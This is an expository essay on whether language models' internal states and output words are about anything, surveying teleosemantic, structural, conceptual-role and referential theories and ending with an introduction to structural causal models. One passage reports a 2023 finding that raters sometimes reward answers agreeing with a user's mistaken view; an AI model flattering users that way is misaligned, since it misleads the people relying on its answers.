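Some states seem to be about things in the way maps are. States correspond structurally to things if we can pair them so that whenever two states stand in some relation, the things paired with them stand in a matching relation. Neighbouring parts of a frog's visual brain respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, and this helps the frog aim its tongue. The correspondence helps explain how F can be about something on the left, but not why it is about a fly.

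Correspondences are too easy to find to settle what a state is about. Five beads on a string correspond to five weekdays in order, and also to five cities ranked by rainfall. Shea therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence, as a traveller does when using the match between a map's lines and the streets to reach the station. But we also have to know what counts as success before we can call a map wrong, so we still need to settle what the system's function is.

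A language model's activity for "rain" may be more similar to its activity for "drizzle" than to its activity for "drought". These similarities match the weather, but they also match how people use the words. Landau and Keren raise this problem for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, models organise their inputs in increasingly similar ways as they grow because they are all approximating one underlying reality. The evidence comes from measuring how similarly each network responds to every pair of inputs, then comparing those similarities between networks. A close match on this measure doesn't establish whether either network's states are about weather or words. Landau and Keren also cite later work showing that larger models have more accidental matches, and that many of the reported effects disappeared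 after correcting for this.

Explanations based on structure and selection may be compatible. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (2024) defends a pluralist view, arguing that cognitive scientists already use several notions of content to explain behaviour. On that view, selection might explain what F is about, and structure might explain where the frog takes it to be.

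### Conceptual role

In 1986, Ned Block defended the theory that a state's content depends partly on its conceptual role, the part it plays in reasoning, perception and decisions. The theory is appealing for a word like "and". Someone who infers "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet", and who joins two statements with "and", seems to know everything about what "and" means. Similarly, the belief that it is raining leads someone to expect wet streets, infer that there are clouds and take an umbrella.

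F has almost no conceptual role. It links a sight to a flick of the tongue, and would do so whether it were about flies, food or small dark moving things. R may have a much richer role, since it could affect what the model writes about umbrellas, floods and cancelled cricket matches. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning through roles of this kind. They add that we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to find out whether those states have meaning, since we can't determine this from the model's design, training data or training objective.

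One objection is that no two people make all the same inferences about rain. If every inference matters, a meteorologist and a child have different concepts, so they can't disagree about whether it is raining. If only some inferences matter, philosophers have not agreed on a principle for choosing them.

The other objection is more serious for R. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that indefinitely many networks of states could be coherent, and asks what connects one of them to our world. The same question arises for the equation-solver described earlier. Block himself didn't think a state's role inside the head determines what it refers to, and he combined that role with a second factor, the state's relation to the world. Piantadosi and Hill could therefore be right about R's role while leaving open whether R is about rain.

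### Consciousness

The view that aboutness derives from conscious experience is called phenomenal intentionality. When you watch rain through a window, your experience seems to be about rain regardless of your evolutionary history or whether anyone interprets you. Supporters also argue that experience makes content definite where other relations don't. Whenever there is a rabbit there are also attached rabbit parts, so it is hard to tell from correlation or selection which of the two a state is about, but a person consciously thinking about a rabbit seems to know which one they mean.

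The usual objection is that many states with content aren't conscious. You still believe that Paris is in France when you are asleep. Cells in the visual cortex detect edges, and neuroscientists explain what we see partly by what those cells represent, though nobody experiences the work of a single cell. Supporters of the view can say that such states have content only because they are connected to conscious ones, or they can deny that the states have content and explain what the cells do some other way.

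On this view, no experiment on F or R could settle whether it is about anything without an accepted test for consciousness.

### The vector grounding problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything except to the people who interpret them. He gave the example of the learner with only a single-language dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same question about language models, which convert each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and calculate further vectors from it. They call this the vector grounding problem.

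Harnad's solution was to connect symbols to sensory representations, such as an image of a horse's shape. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only connects one representation to another and doesn't explain what makes the image about horses. "Grounding" can also mean connecting a word to other words, establishing a shared understanding between speakers, or linking language to a database. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that none of these solves the problem, which requires a connection between a representation and the thing it represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

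Goldstein and Levinstein separate two challenges that people often treat as one. The first is that a language model receives only text, which concerns the information condition. The second is that training rewards the model only for predicting the next word, which concerns function.

Coelho Mollo and Millière have a good answer to the challenge about input. People who live in the world wrote the training text, so its content depends partly on how the world is. We also learn about quarks and ancient cities through long chains of this kind. In their 2026 summary of the argument, they accept that language models depend completely on such chains, and that this makes them substantially different from animals.

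The dispute about R's function is about which kind of mistake R can make. R becomes active whenever a text concerns rain, including "it never rains here" and storms in novels, so its activity is little evidence of whether it rained anywhere. If R responded to "she rained blows on the door", it would misrepresent the sentence's topic. To misrepresent the weather, R would have to contribute to something more like a claim, for example that Bergen had rain last Tuesday.

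### Does predicting text give a state a function in the world?

The philosopher Patrick Butlin accepts that content depends on function, and argues from this that pretraining alone does not enable a model to represent the things words refer to. He asks what information a system's parts must carry for the whole system to perform its function. GPT-3's function was to produce likely continuations of text, so it needed information about which words had appeared, in what order, and which words usually follow them. Butlin concludes that it could represent the words "skin" and "rash" but not skin or rashes. By the same reasoning, R is about the word "rain".

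GPT-3 could answer many trivia questions, such as who was king of England just before John. Butlin says that this could be because it represented that John succeeded Richard I, or because it represented that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. He prefers the second explanation, partly because we should expect GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions too. He also does not think that using GPT-3 to answer questions changed what its states were about, since this use did not shape the network.

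Butlin argues that a medical chatbot could represent a rash on a user's leg even if it only ever received typed messages, because its function would be to diagnose the user, and its success would depend on whether the user had a rash.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training gives ordinary chatbots functions like this. They illustrate the argument with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request x. Judges prefer one answer, a₊, to the other, a₋. If P₀ is the model before this training and P is the model now, the method compares

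m = log[P(a₊ | x) / P₀(a₊ | x)] − log[P(a₋ | x) / P₀(a₋ | x)]

When m is positive, the model has shifted towards the preferred answer more than towards the rejected one. Training adjusts the weights to increase m over many pairs. Suppose the judges choose answers only for their factual accuracy, and R affects the model's answers about rainfall. If R makes accurate answers more likely, training will preserve or strengthen its influence. R then has the function of carrying information about rain, and it can misrepresent rain when the model gets an answer wrong. R can have this function even if the model is wrong most of the time, just as sperm cells have the function of reaching an egg even though most never do.

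The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a comparatively small amount of extra training should give a model intentionality, when pretraining is what made these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having states with content, and that simple animals have such states. R might also exist before post-training and acquire a new function during it, much as feathers probably evolved for warmth or display before they helped animals to fly. Selection has since preserved feathers partly because they help with flight.

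### Do raters reward truth or plausibility?

The formula for m has no term for the weather, so rain affects the training only by affecting which answer the judges prefer. Rome gets more rain in a year than London, roughly 800 millimetres against 600, but London has the reputation for rain. If a user asks which city is wetter, judges who look up the figures will prefer "Rome". Judges who go by what sounds right may well prefer "London", and training then rewards R for helping the model match a popular belief.

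Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a convincingly written answer that agrees with the user's mistaken view to a correct one. On most questions, though, what raters believe is true, so training selects for tracking both truth and belief. This leaves the same uncertainty as with the frog, where selection for catching flies was also selection for catching small dark moving things. The frog's case is clearer in one respect, because a fly feeds the frog whatever anybody thinks, whereas raters won't reward an accurate answer they believe is false.

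A defender can point out that teachers' opinions determine schoolchildren's marks too, and we don't conclude that the children's thoughts are only about what teachers believe. But children also have many direct dealings with rain that could give their states a function, while a chatbot may have only the ratings. The comparison works better when raters or a program check answers against records. A model rewarded for how closely its forecasts matched the rainfall that gauges later measured would be a much clearer case of a system with states about rain.

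Coelho Mollo and Millière's reply to Butlin is therefore sound if the ratings follow the facts, as the two stipulate in their example. Whether a given chatbot's ratings do so depends on how its developer collected them and which subjects they cover. Careful ratings of medical answers wouldn't by themselves give R a function concerning rain.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that the function of a system's parts can come from what people use the system for, rather than from its training. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, and any part that helps by carrying information about rain has the function of carrying that information. The engineers needn't know that the part exists. In the paper's example, Roman builders wanted concrete that would last in seawater, and certain minerals in it formed structures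 that resist fracture. The paper argues that forming these structures was the minerals' function, although no Roman could have known about them.

This account allows for error and fits the way engineers study networks, since they usually want to know how well a model will do its present task. But it makes content depend on people's purposes. If a company stopped using a chatbot for weather questions and used it to write fantasy novels instead, R could stop being about actual rain even though the network's weights hadn't changed. This resembles the derived intentionality of a fuel gauge, and a sceptic who denies that networks have original intentionality could accept the whole account.

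### A model that was only pretrained

The argument about ratings doesn't apply to a model that has never received any. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with a model that was only pretrained but by coincidence ends up with the same weights as a post-trained one. They say that the states which get their content from ratings in the post-trained model would lack that content in the model that was only pretrained.

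They also make a separate, more tentative argument about pretrained models. There are far more descriptions than situations, so a network with limited storage can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions. If R helps predict "umbrella", "puddle" and "cancelled" because all three depend on rain, training may preserve R because R tracks rain.

This reply to Butlin is better than it may first appear. F tracks flies as a means to feeding the frog, which is itself a means to having offspring. In the same way, R could have the function of tracking rain as a means to predicting text.

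The difficulty is that text can be wrong about the world. Suppose nearly everyone writes that London gets more rain than Rome, when it actually gets less. During pretraining, a network does better by predicting what people write than by predicting the truth, so a state that tracked the actual rainfall would make its predictions worse. Coelho Mollo and Millière's best example is a network that learned from records of legal moves in the board game Othello and developed states that track the positions of the pieces. The rules guarantee that legal moves fit the position, so these records can't contain a popular mistake like the one about London. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that ordinary text has no such guarantee and restrict their claim to limited domains.

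### Cameras and bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a system needs neither a camera nor a body to have states about the world, though many people expect either one to solve the problem. In their view, a text-only chatbot can acquire functions concerning the world from accurate ratings. They also argue that a camera or body is not enough, because training must have selected the system's states for carrying information about the world.

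Their example of a system with visual input is CLIP, a network that learned to match photographs with captions. Its training rewarded only correct matches, so they doubt that its states have the function of tracking things beyond the pictures and words. This is in tension with their argument about pretraining. If tracking rain is an efficient way to predict sentences about it, it should also be an efficient way to match photographs of wet streets with captions. The photographs even have a more direct causal connection to rain than most sentences do. So they have either understated the case that CLIP has states about the world or overstated the case that purely pretrained language models do.

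Their argument that adding a body isn't enough is stronger. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a separate controller moves a robot. Suppose someone asks such a robot to bring in the washing if it rains, and it leaves the washing out in a downpour. The failure changes nothing in the language model, so it can't give R a function it didn't already have. The language model is in some ways like Searle's man in the room, who operates a robot without knowing it.

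Newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence, learn from images, language and movements together. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this kind of training can select states because they help the robot bring about a result in the world. How directly it does so depends on the training method. OpenVLA, another robot model they discuss, learned to predict the movements in recorded demonstrations. Its training rewarded matching the demonstrator, so success affected the training only because most of the demonstrations were successful. If a robot were instead rewarded when the washing stayed dry, its training would depend more directly on the result.

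Even a system that meets every condition may not have states about the same things as our thoughts. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's unusual training could give it contents that don't match any human concept. R might be about some mixture of rain, spray and wet laundry that matters for the system's rewards. They also ask whether the model or the whole system has the content when a language model is combined with a memory and tools. If a program fetches readings from a rain gauge and gives them to the model, the best candidate for a state about today's rain may be a state of the whole system, not of the network.

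### Verdicts on three systems

In this table, the post-trained model has learned from ratings of factual accuracy, and the robot has a camera and has learned from whether its own actions succeeded. Each entry is an answer to the question "Is R about rain?"

| Theory | Pretrained model | Post-trained model | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information alone | Yes, but also about words and everything else R correlates with | Same | Same, though with a shorter causal chain |
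| Asymmetric dependence | Probably about text | Probably about text | More plausibly yes, since rain can affect R without anyone's words |
| Teleosemantics | No for Butlin; possible in limited domains for Coelho Mollo and Millière | Yes, if ratings about rain followed the facts | Yes, if its success depended on tracking rain |
| Deployment functions | Only if people use it for a task that depends on facts about rain | Yes, if people use it to answer questions about rain | Yes, if people use it for tasks that depend on rain |
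| Structural correspondence | Unclear, since the structure matches both weather and word use | Yes, if accurate answers depended on the match with weather | Yes, if successful actions depended on that match |
| Conceptual role | R may have much of the role of a thought about rain, but its reference is left open | Same | Closer to a human thought, since the role can include perception and action |
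| Phenomenal intentionality | Only with a suitable connection to conscious experience | Same | Same |

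## Do the words a language model produces refer to anything?

The word "rain" in a language model's output might refer to rain whether or not any state inside the network is about rain. Similarly, a clerk who knows no Latin can copy a medieval charter letter by letter, and the names in his copy will refer to the same abbots and fields as the names in the original, even though he doesn't know who or what they are.

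Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, introduce the question with two cases adapted from Putnam. At a picnic, some ants happen to form a pattern in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. It was Gödel who proved this, so Luke is wrong, but he has still said something about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, whereas the ants haven't said anything about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model's output is more like the ants' pattern or Luke's text.

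### The octopus

The symbol grounding problem is Harnad's question of how a computer's symbols could mean anything in their own right. Harnad illustrated it with a dictionary written in a single language, while Bender and Koller's 2020 story uses an undersea cable instead.

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen land, but it is good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a catapult that fires coconuts, the octopus can reply with the sort of praise B used to give, although it doesn't know what a coconut is. But when A writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus can't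 give a useful answer.

The story depends on a premise about form and meaning. Rhee (2026) explains in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks, pixels or bytes. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what the speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form can't learn this relation, because the form doesn't contain it.

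The bear example is the weakest part of the argument. A current chatbot will give sensible advice about fending off a bear, because people have written a great deal about bears. Bender and Koller can answer that the octopus had only two islanders to learn from, and that good advice wouldn't prove understanding anyway. But then the argument depends entirely on its premise, which can mean different things. Marks alone don't determine what they refer to, since "water" refers to a different liquid on Twin Earth. It doesn't follow that a system which receives only marks can't produce words that refer, because the Latin clerk also receives only marks and still produces words that refer.

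Mandelkern and Linzen point out that Bender and Koller's main argument is about whether a system could learn what words mean, which is different from whether its words refer. Concluding from the octopus thought experiment that a model's words refer to nothing requires the further premise that a word refers only if whoever produces it can tell what it refers to.

### Names passed along a chain

An older theory of names, usually credited to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, would supply this missing step. It holds that competent speakers associate each name with a description, and that the name refers to whatever fits the description. But suppose the sentence Luke texted is the only thing he has ever read about Peano. The only substantial description he associates with "Peano" is "the person who proved that arithmetic is incomplete", which fits Gödel. The theory therefore implies that Luke's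 text is about Gödel and is true, which is clearly the wrong result.

Saul Kripke used cases like this against the description theory and proposed that a name refers through a chain of speakers. Someone first attaches the name to a person or thing, either by pointing to it or by giving a description that picks it out. Other people hear the name and pass it on. A speaker at the far end of the chain may know nothing accurate about Richard Feynman, and be unable to tell him from another physicist, but can still refer to him because the chain leads back to him.

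Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models may be able to join such chains. Their training text consists of words that people have already used to refer to things, and those words have a history of use even if the model has no access to it. If a model belongs to the community that uses "Peano" for Peano, its word refers to Peano, just as Luke's does, even if the model has no experience of him and no true beliefs about him.

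They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only through text on a screen. If Izzy gradually learned to use the screen as other people do, we would presumably accept that his messages about Peano were about Peano. The example is a good answer to the objection that models are too isolated from the world, but a weaker answer to the objection that models lack the right sort of mind, because Izzy is a human who wants things and means what he types.

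### Does passing on a name take an intention?

Kripke added the condition that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to my pet aardvark, I have started a new chain and am no longer talking about the emperor. If language models can't intend anything, it seems they can't pass on names.

Whether a language model can have this intention depends largely on how demanding the intention is. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the idea that a speaker must intend to refer to whatever fits their beliefs, because Luke would fail that test. They find it more plausible that a speaker must intend to use the word as their community does. But young children use names successfully without being able to think about linguistic communities, so this intention could at most be implicit. Mandelkern and Linzen leave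 open whether a language model can have even an implicit intention of this kind.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no intentions and argues that their words can still refer. He points out that people don't renew their intention each time they say "Obama". They need it when they first pick up the name, and after that it is enough that they don't decide to use the name differently. The original intention is meant to keep their use of the name continuous with other people's. According to Koch, a language model's design ensures this continuity, because engineers build the model to continue using words as they are used in its training text.

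A model will call your aardvark Napoleon if you ask it to. This fits Koch's account reasonably well, because the model is then continuing your use of the name instead of the historians'. Koch notes that a reference picked up this way usually lasts only as long as the chat.

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler makes the more basic objection that training does not connect a model to these chains at all. On this view, the training text serves only as data about which words follow which. Someone could count how often "and" occurs in Kant's books, and the count would be the same whether or not Kant meant anything. Wheeler bases the meaning of a model's output on its designers' intentions instead. A thermostat has no intentions, but its display can state the temperature correctly because somebody designed it to. The comparison with counting is poor, however, because a count produces a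 number, whereas a language model produces the name again, in sentences much like those it came from. Words can also still refer after a process that ignores their meaning, as they do when a photocopier, which responds only to light and dark, copies a page.

Others, including Jessica Pepp in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025), deny that any substitute for an intention is needed. In a talk, *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, she argues that words can get meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them, and also from the language itself. On her view, human speech has both kinds of meaning and a model's output has only the second, but that doesn't make its meaning an illusion. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, likewise argue that an ordinary theory of human language already covers chatbots, since even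 people sometimes produce words that differ from what they had in mind. For example, if you say "Tuesday" when you were thinking of Thursday, the word you said still means Tuesday.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, argues that producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar is enough for them to have their usual meaning. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, gives a counterexample. Suppose he utters "Buguhajorishka" at random, and somebody happens to have that name. His grammar is perfect, but he hasn't referred to that person, because nothing connects his word to them.

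### Which bat?

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) make the most developed case on the other side in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners naturally took it to mean a cricket bat. They extend the point to words like "he" and "tall", whose interpretation depends on what the speaker has in mind, and then to language in general. Any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and they argue that only a speaker's attitudes, which may be implicit, can connect it to the conventions of English.

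Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat can. Hattangadi and Schoubye say there is no fact about whether its word "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment. We take it to mean the animal because that makes the answer useful. We pretend that a competent speaker wrote the answer and give it what they call "ersatz meaning", but we can still learn from it.

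This argument relies partly on Hattangadi and Schoubye's claim that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to equipment, so nothing inside the model could settle which is meant. The claim is true only of the vector a model starts with. A transformer updates that vector using the surrounding words, so "bank" ends up with different vectors in texts about rivers and about money, as Grindrod explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024). The chatbot's state when it writes "bat" therefore differs between an answer about mammals and one about cricket. This difference could select between the two existing English words, as Sita's intention did.

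Hattangadi and Schoubye also argue that a set of vectors, like a set of letters, has endlessly many possible interpretations, and that sensitivity to context doesn't determine which is correct. But this is the vector grounding problem again, which is about what the model's internal states represent. If the model's words don't depend on those states for their meaning, as Pepp holds, the problem doesn't threaten the words' meaning.

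### Libraries and photocopiers

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which transmit what people know without knowing anything themselves. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop this into a view they call bibliotechnism. On this view, models are cultural technologies with no beliefs, desires or intentions, and any meaning in their output must derive from the meaning of text that people wrote, as a photocopy's meaning derives from the original.

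The obvious difficulty is that models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald approach it by considering simpler programs. One picks words at random from its training text and prints them. Each "Shakespeare" it prints is in effect a copy, and refers to the poet. If it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the individual words have meaning but the sentence does not, because the words are in that order only by chance. Another program takes a sentence and swaps each name for a different one. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564", which is new and false but still meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of a sentence that somebody meant.

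Preserving grammar is not always enough. "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald propose that the output must also depend on the intelligibility of the training text, meaning that someone could understand it according to the conventions of the language. They offer a rough test with two parts:

- A model trained on intelligible text would reliably produce intelligible text.
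- A model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

Current language models pass both parts, so their new sentences can inherit meaning as well as their individual words.

Hattangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility. They imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on English* texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English and produce the same outputs. But the English* texts would be just as intelligible to the people who wrote them, so the example changes only what the texts mean. The example also fits the comparison of models to photocopiers, since identical photocopiers in the two communities would produce identical pages, and each page would mean what its original meant.

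The case that a model's output refers is fairly strong for familiar words. This case doesn't depend on the model understanding anything, and the main alternative implies that a model's correct answer to a question about bats isn't about bats.

### Relations and commitments

Conceptual role theories hold that meaning lies in the relations among concepts, so words can have meaning without chains leading back to the world. For Piantadosi and Hill, a model that connects "postage stamp" in the right ways to letters, payment and delivery has much of what a person who understands the term has, even if it has never encountered a stamp. Mandelkern and Linzen add that if using a word requires drawing appropriate inferences from it, this should be one of the easier requirements for a model to meet, because models learn connections between words.

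Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that a conceptual role isn't enough to give even "and" its meaning. An AND-gate, an electrical component, gives a high voltage exactly when both its inputs are high, just as "A and B" is true exactly when A and B both are, yet nobody thinks the component means "and". They conclude that the pattern amounts to the meaning of "and" only when A and B are already claims that can be true or false. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to get all meaning from structure, but less of a problem for someone who thinks the names in A and B already refer because of their history and uses conceptual roles to explain the rest.

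Inferentialists such as Robert Brandom also connect meaning with inference, but they explain inference in terms of what speakers owe one another. If you assert that it is raining, you commit yourself to the streets being wet. If someone challenges you, you owe them a reason, and you should take the claim back if you can't give one. A parrot trained to say "that's red" when it sees red things makes the right sound but doesn't commit itself to anything, so on this view it hasn't claimed that anything is red.

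A chatbot does better than the parrot, since it can give reasons and withdraw its claims. Tortoreto (2026) argues in *Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models* that it still doesn't participate in the practice, because nobody can hold it answerable for what it says. He places models between words on a page and people. In his view, a model's intentionality is derived but "dynamic", because the model produces new sentences suited to new contexts. He treats training on human ratings as adjusting the model to people's standards rather than its own. He also thinks a system with a different architecture could in principle become answerable.

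A chatbot isn't answerable for what it says, but this seems a better reason to deny that it makes commitments than to deny that its words mean anything. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The commitment was the airline's, but there was a commitment to enforce only because the chatbot's words meant something definite about fares.

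Rhee proposes that reference is a "profile" of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences and habits of correction, rather than a single link between a word and a thing. People build these profiles partly through their senses and their lives with others, while models can have only what comes through language. This suggests that reference comes in degrees. A model that can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, and keep to the right one through a long conversation, has much of the profile that a resident of either city has.

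But Luke has almost no profile for Peano and still refers to him. Perhaps only a speaker's ability to use a name comes in degrees, and not whether the name refers. Rhee doesn't reject the causal chains, and his account works better as an explanation of how a model uses the reference it inherits.

### A name nobody has used before

Inheritance can't explain every case. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe them. It described "Marion Starlight", a critic of the French monarchy who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. If the model did the task properly, nobody in its training text had ever called him that, so there was no existing reference to inherit. They call the problem of explaining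 how such new names could refer the novel reference problem.

A bibliotechnist needs another human source for the reference. The people who rated the model's answers are an unlikely source, since a model trained without such ratings could probably do the task. The model's makers are also unlikely. One team might build a model as a chatbot, and another might build the same model to measure the probability of sentences. It would be odd if only the first team's model could refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald find readers a more promising source, but worry that this would make it too easy for something to count as meaningful. If a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" before wet nights, we could learn about the weather from it, but it wouldn't be speaking English.

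The user seems a better candidate for what gives the new name its reference than Lederman and Mahowald allow. A user who asks for a new name for a real person in effect stipulates that the name will stand for whoever the model describes. Lederman and Mahowald object that the name would still refer if a program picking words at random had happened to produce the same request. But by their own account, a sentence produced that way has no meaning as a whole, so it wouldn't be a request, and it is much less obvious that the reply would then name anyone.

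Only Lederman and Mahowald discuss this example. The other rows give what each view appears to imply.

| View | What could connect "Marion Starlight" to someone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koch: causal chains | A description can start a new chain | Refers to whoever the description fits |
| Grindrod, following Gareth Evans | Models can use existing names but can't be the source of a naming practice | The model's use alone can't make it refer |
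| Pepp: meaning from the language | English has no such name | Refers only if the conversation has added it to the language |
| Wheeler: designers' intentions | Models handle names much like descriptions | Refers to whoever the description fits |
| Lederman and Mahowald: bibliotechnism | There is no earlier use to copy | Refers only if a user, reader or other person supplies the reference |
| Hattangadi and Schoubye: intentions required | The model has none | Refers to nobody, though readers may pretend otherwise |
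| Piantadosi and Hill: conceptual role | The name's relations to "pamphlet", "execution" and so on | Has some meaning, with its reference left open |
| Inferentialism, with Tortoreto's view of models | The user can answer for claims about Starlight, but the model can't | Depends on the user's taking up the name |
| Rhee: referential profiles | A few clues | Refers weakly at first, and better as the conversation adds detail |

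Lederman and Mahowald consider giving up bibliotechnism as a simpler solution. On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. If he is right, GPT-4 may have chosen Robespierre and intended the name to refer to him, as a person playing the game would.

The description alone may not be enough to identify Robespierre, because Louis de Saint-Just also served on the Committee of Public Safety and was guillotined on the same day. One could test whether the model had settled on either man by rerunning the conversation many times from the end of the description, asking each time where Marion Starlight was born. If the model nearly always answers Arras, Robespierre's birthplace, that is consistent with its having settled on him before the question. If it sometimes answers Decize, where Saint-Just was born, it may not have settled on either man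 until it was asked.

### Disagreements about language and about models

We would learn something about a model from that experiment, but most of the dispute over familiar names is about language, and no experiment on a model would settle it. Koch and Hattangadi and Schoubye all assume or argue that models lack the relevant intentions. They still disagree about whether the models' words refer, because they disagree about whether a word's history and the conventions of its language are enough for it to refer. They would disagree in the same way about any other system without intentions that learned to write from human text.

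By contrast, whether a network's states distinguish the two kinds of bat is a question about models, which researchers can investigate by examining those states. Whether a model has intentions depends partly on the model and partly on what intentions are. Someone who follows Dennett will look for patterns in the model's behaviour, while Hattangadi and Schoubye look for internal states that represent what words mean.

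Sceptics can therefore concede that a model's words refer to things without conceding that the model knows much about those things. Luke's text was about Peano, although Luke knew nothing true about Peano's work. Similarly, the word "rain" in a model's output can refer to rain even if the model understands nothing about what causes rain.

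## Why does knowing what goes together not tell you what causes what?

Suppose people who take a vitamin are healthier, on average, than people who don't. The vitamin may be improving their health. But healthy people may be more likely to take the vitamin, or having more money may make people both healthier and more likely to take it. All three explanations fit the same data, but only if the first is true will starting to take the vitamin improve someone's health.

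Two coins, X and Y, each come up 1 half the time and 0 the other half, and they agree on 80% of flips. Both are 1 on 40% of flips, both are 0 on another 40%, and each of the two possible disagreements occurs on 10%. So P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. But we can't tell from this how often Y would come up 1 if we turned X to 1 by hand.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

To answer that, we need a description of how each coin gets its value. A structural causal model provides one. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as having four parts:

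- background variables, whose values come from outside the model
- the variables that the model is meant to explain
- an equation for each of these, which gives its value as a function of its direct causes and some of the background variables
- a probability distribution over the background variables

At least three such models produce the coin data. In each, U is a hidden fair coin and N is a hidden coin that comes up 1 on 20% of flips. A XOR B equals 1 if exactly one of A and B is 1, so X XOR N equals X except on the 20% of flips when N is 1.

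| Model | Equations | Chance that Y = 1 when we see X = 1 | Chance that Y = 1 when we set X to 1 | Chance that X = 1 when we set Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | X = U, Y = X XOR N | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | Y = U, X = Y XOR N | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A hidden coin drives both | X = U, Y = U XOR N | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The do-operator represents setting a variable from outside. To compute P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), we replace the equation for X with X = 1 and leave the other equations unchanged, just as the equation-solver described earlier discarded an equation when a user set Y to 10. If X causes Y, then Y becomes 1 XOR N, which is 1 on 80% of flips. In the other two models, X doesn't appear in the equation for Y, so Y is still 1 on 50% of flips.

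Recording more flips wouldn't help us choose among these models, because any given sequence of flips has the same probability under all of them. Two experiments would be enough, one where we set X and watch Y, and one where we set Y and watch X. A randomised trial works this way. A coin toss decides who gets the drug, so a patient's wealth or health no longer influences whether they take it.

The number of causal models that fit the same observations can grow very quickly. Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, constructs a family of examples that we can picture as 21 lights. A main light is on half the time, and ten upper lights copy it. Each of ten lower lights comes on when the main light and every upper light wired to it are on. Someone who only watches will find all 21 lights on or all 21 off, however they are wired. There are 100 possible wires between the upper and lower lights,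 so 2¹⁰⁰ wirings, or about 10³⁰, fit the observations perfectly. Ten interventions, each holding a different upper light off, are enough to find the right wiring, because the lower lights that never come on during an intervention are the ones wired to the light being held off.

### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about a system into three levels, now known as Pearl's hierarchy:

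- **Association, P(Y | X).** How likely is survival among patients who took the drug?
- **Intervention, P(Y | do(X)).** How likely would survival be if everyone took the drug?
- **Counterfactual, P(Yₓ₌₀ | X = 1, Y = 1).** This patient took the drug and survived. How likely is it that she would have survived without it?

Here Yₓ₌₀ stands for the value Y would have had if X had been 0. With a fully specified structural causal model, we can answer questions at all three levels. To answer a counterfactual question, we infer the background variables from what happened, replace the equation for X with X = 0, and recompute Y. We keep the background values the same, so the answer is about this patient rather than patients in general.

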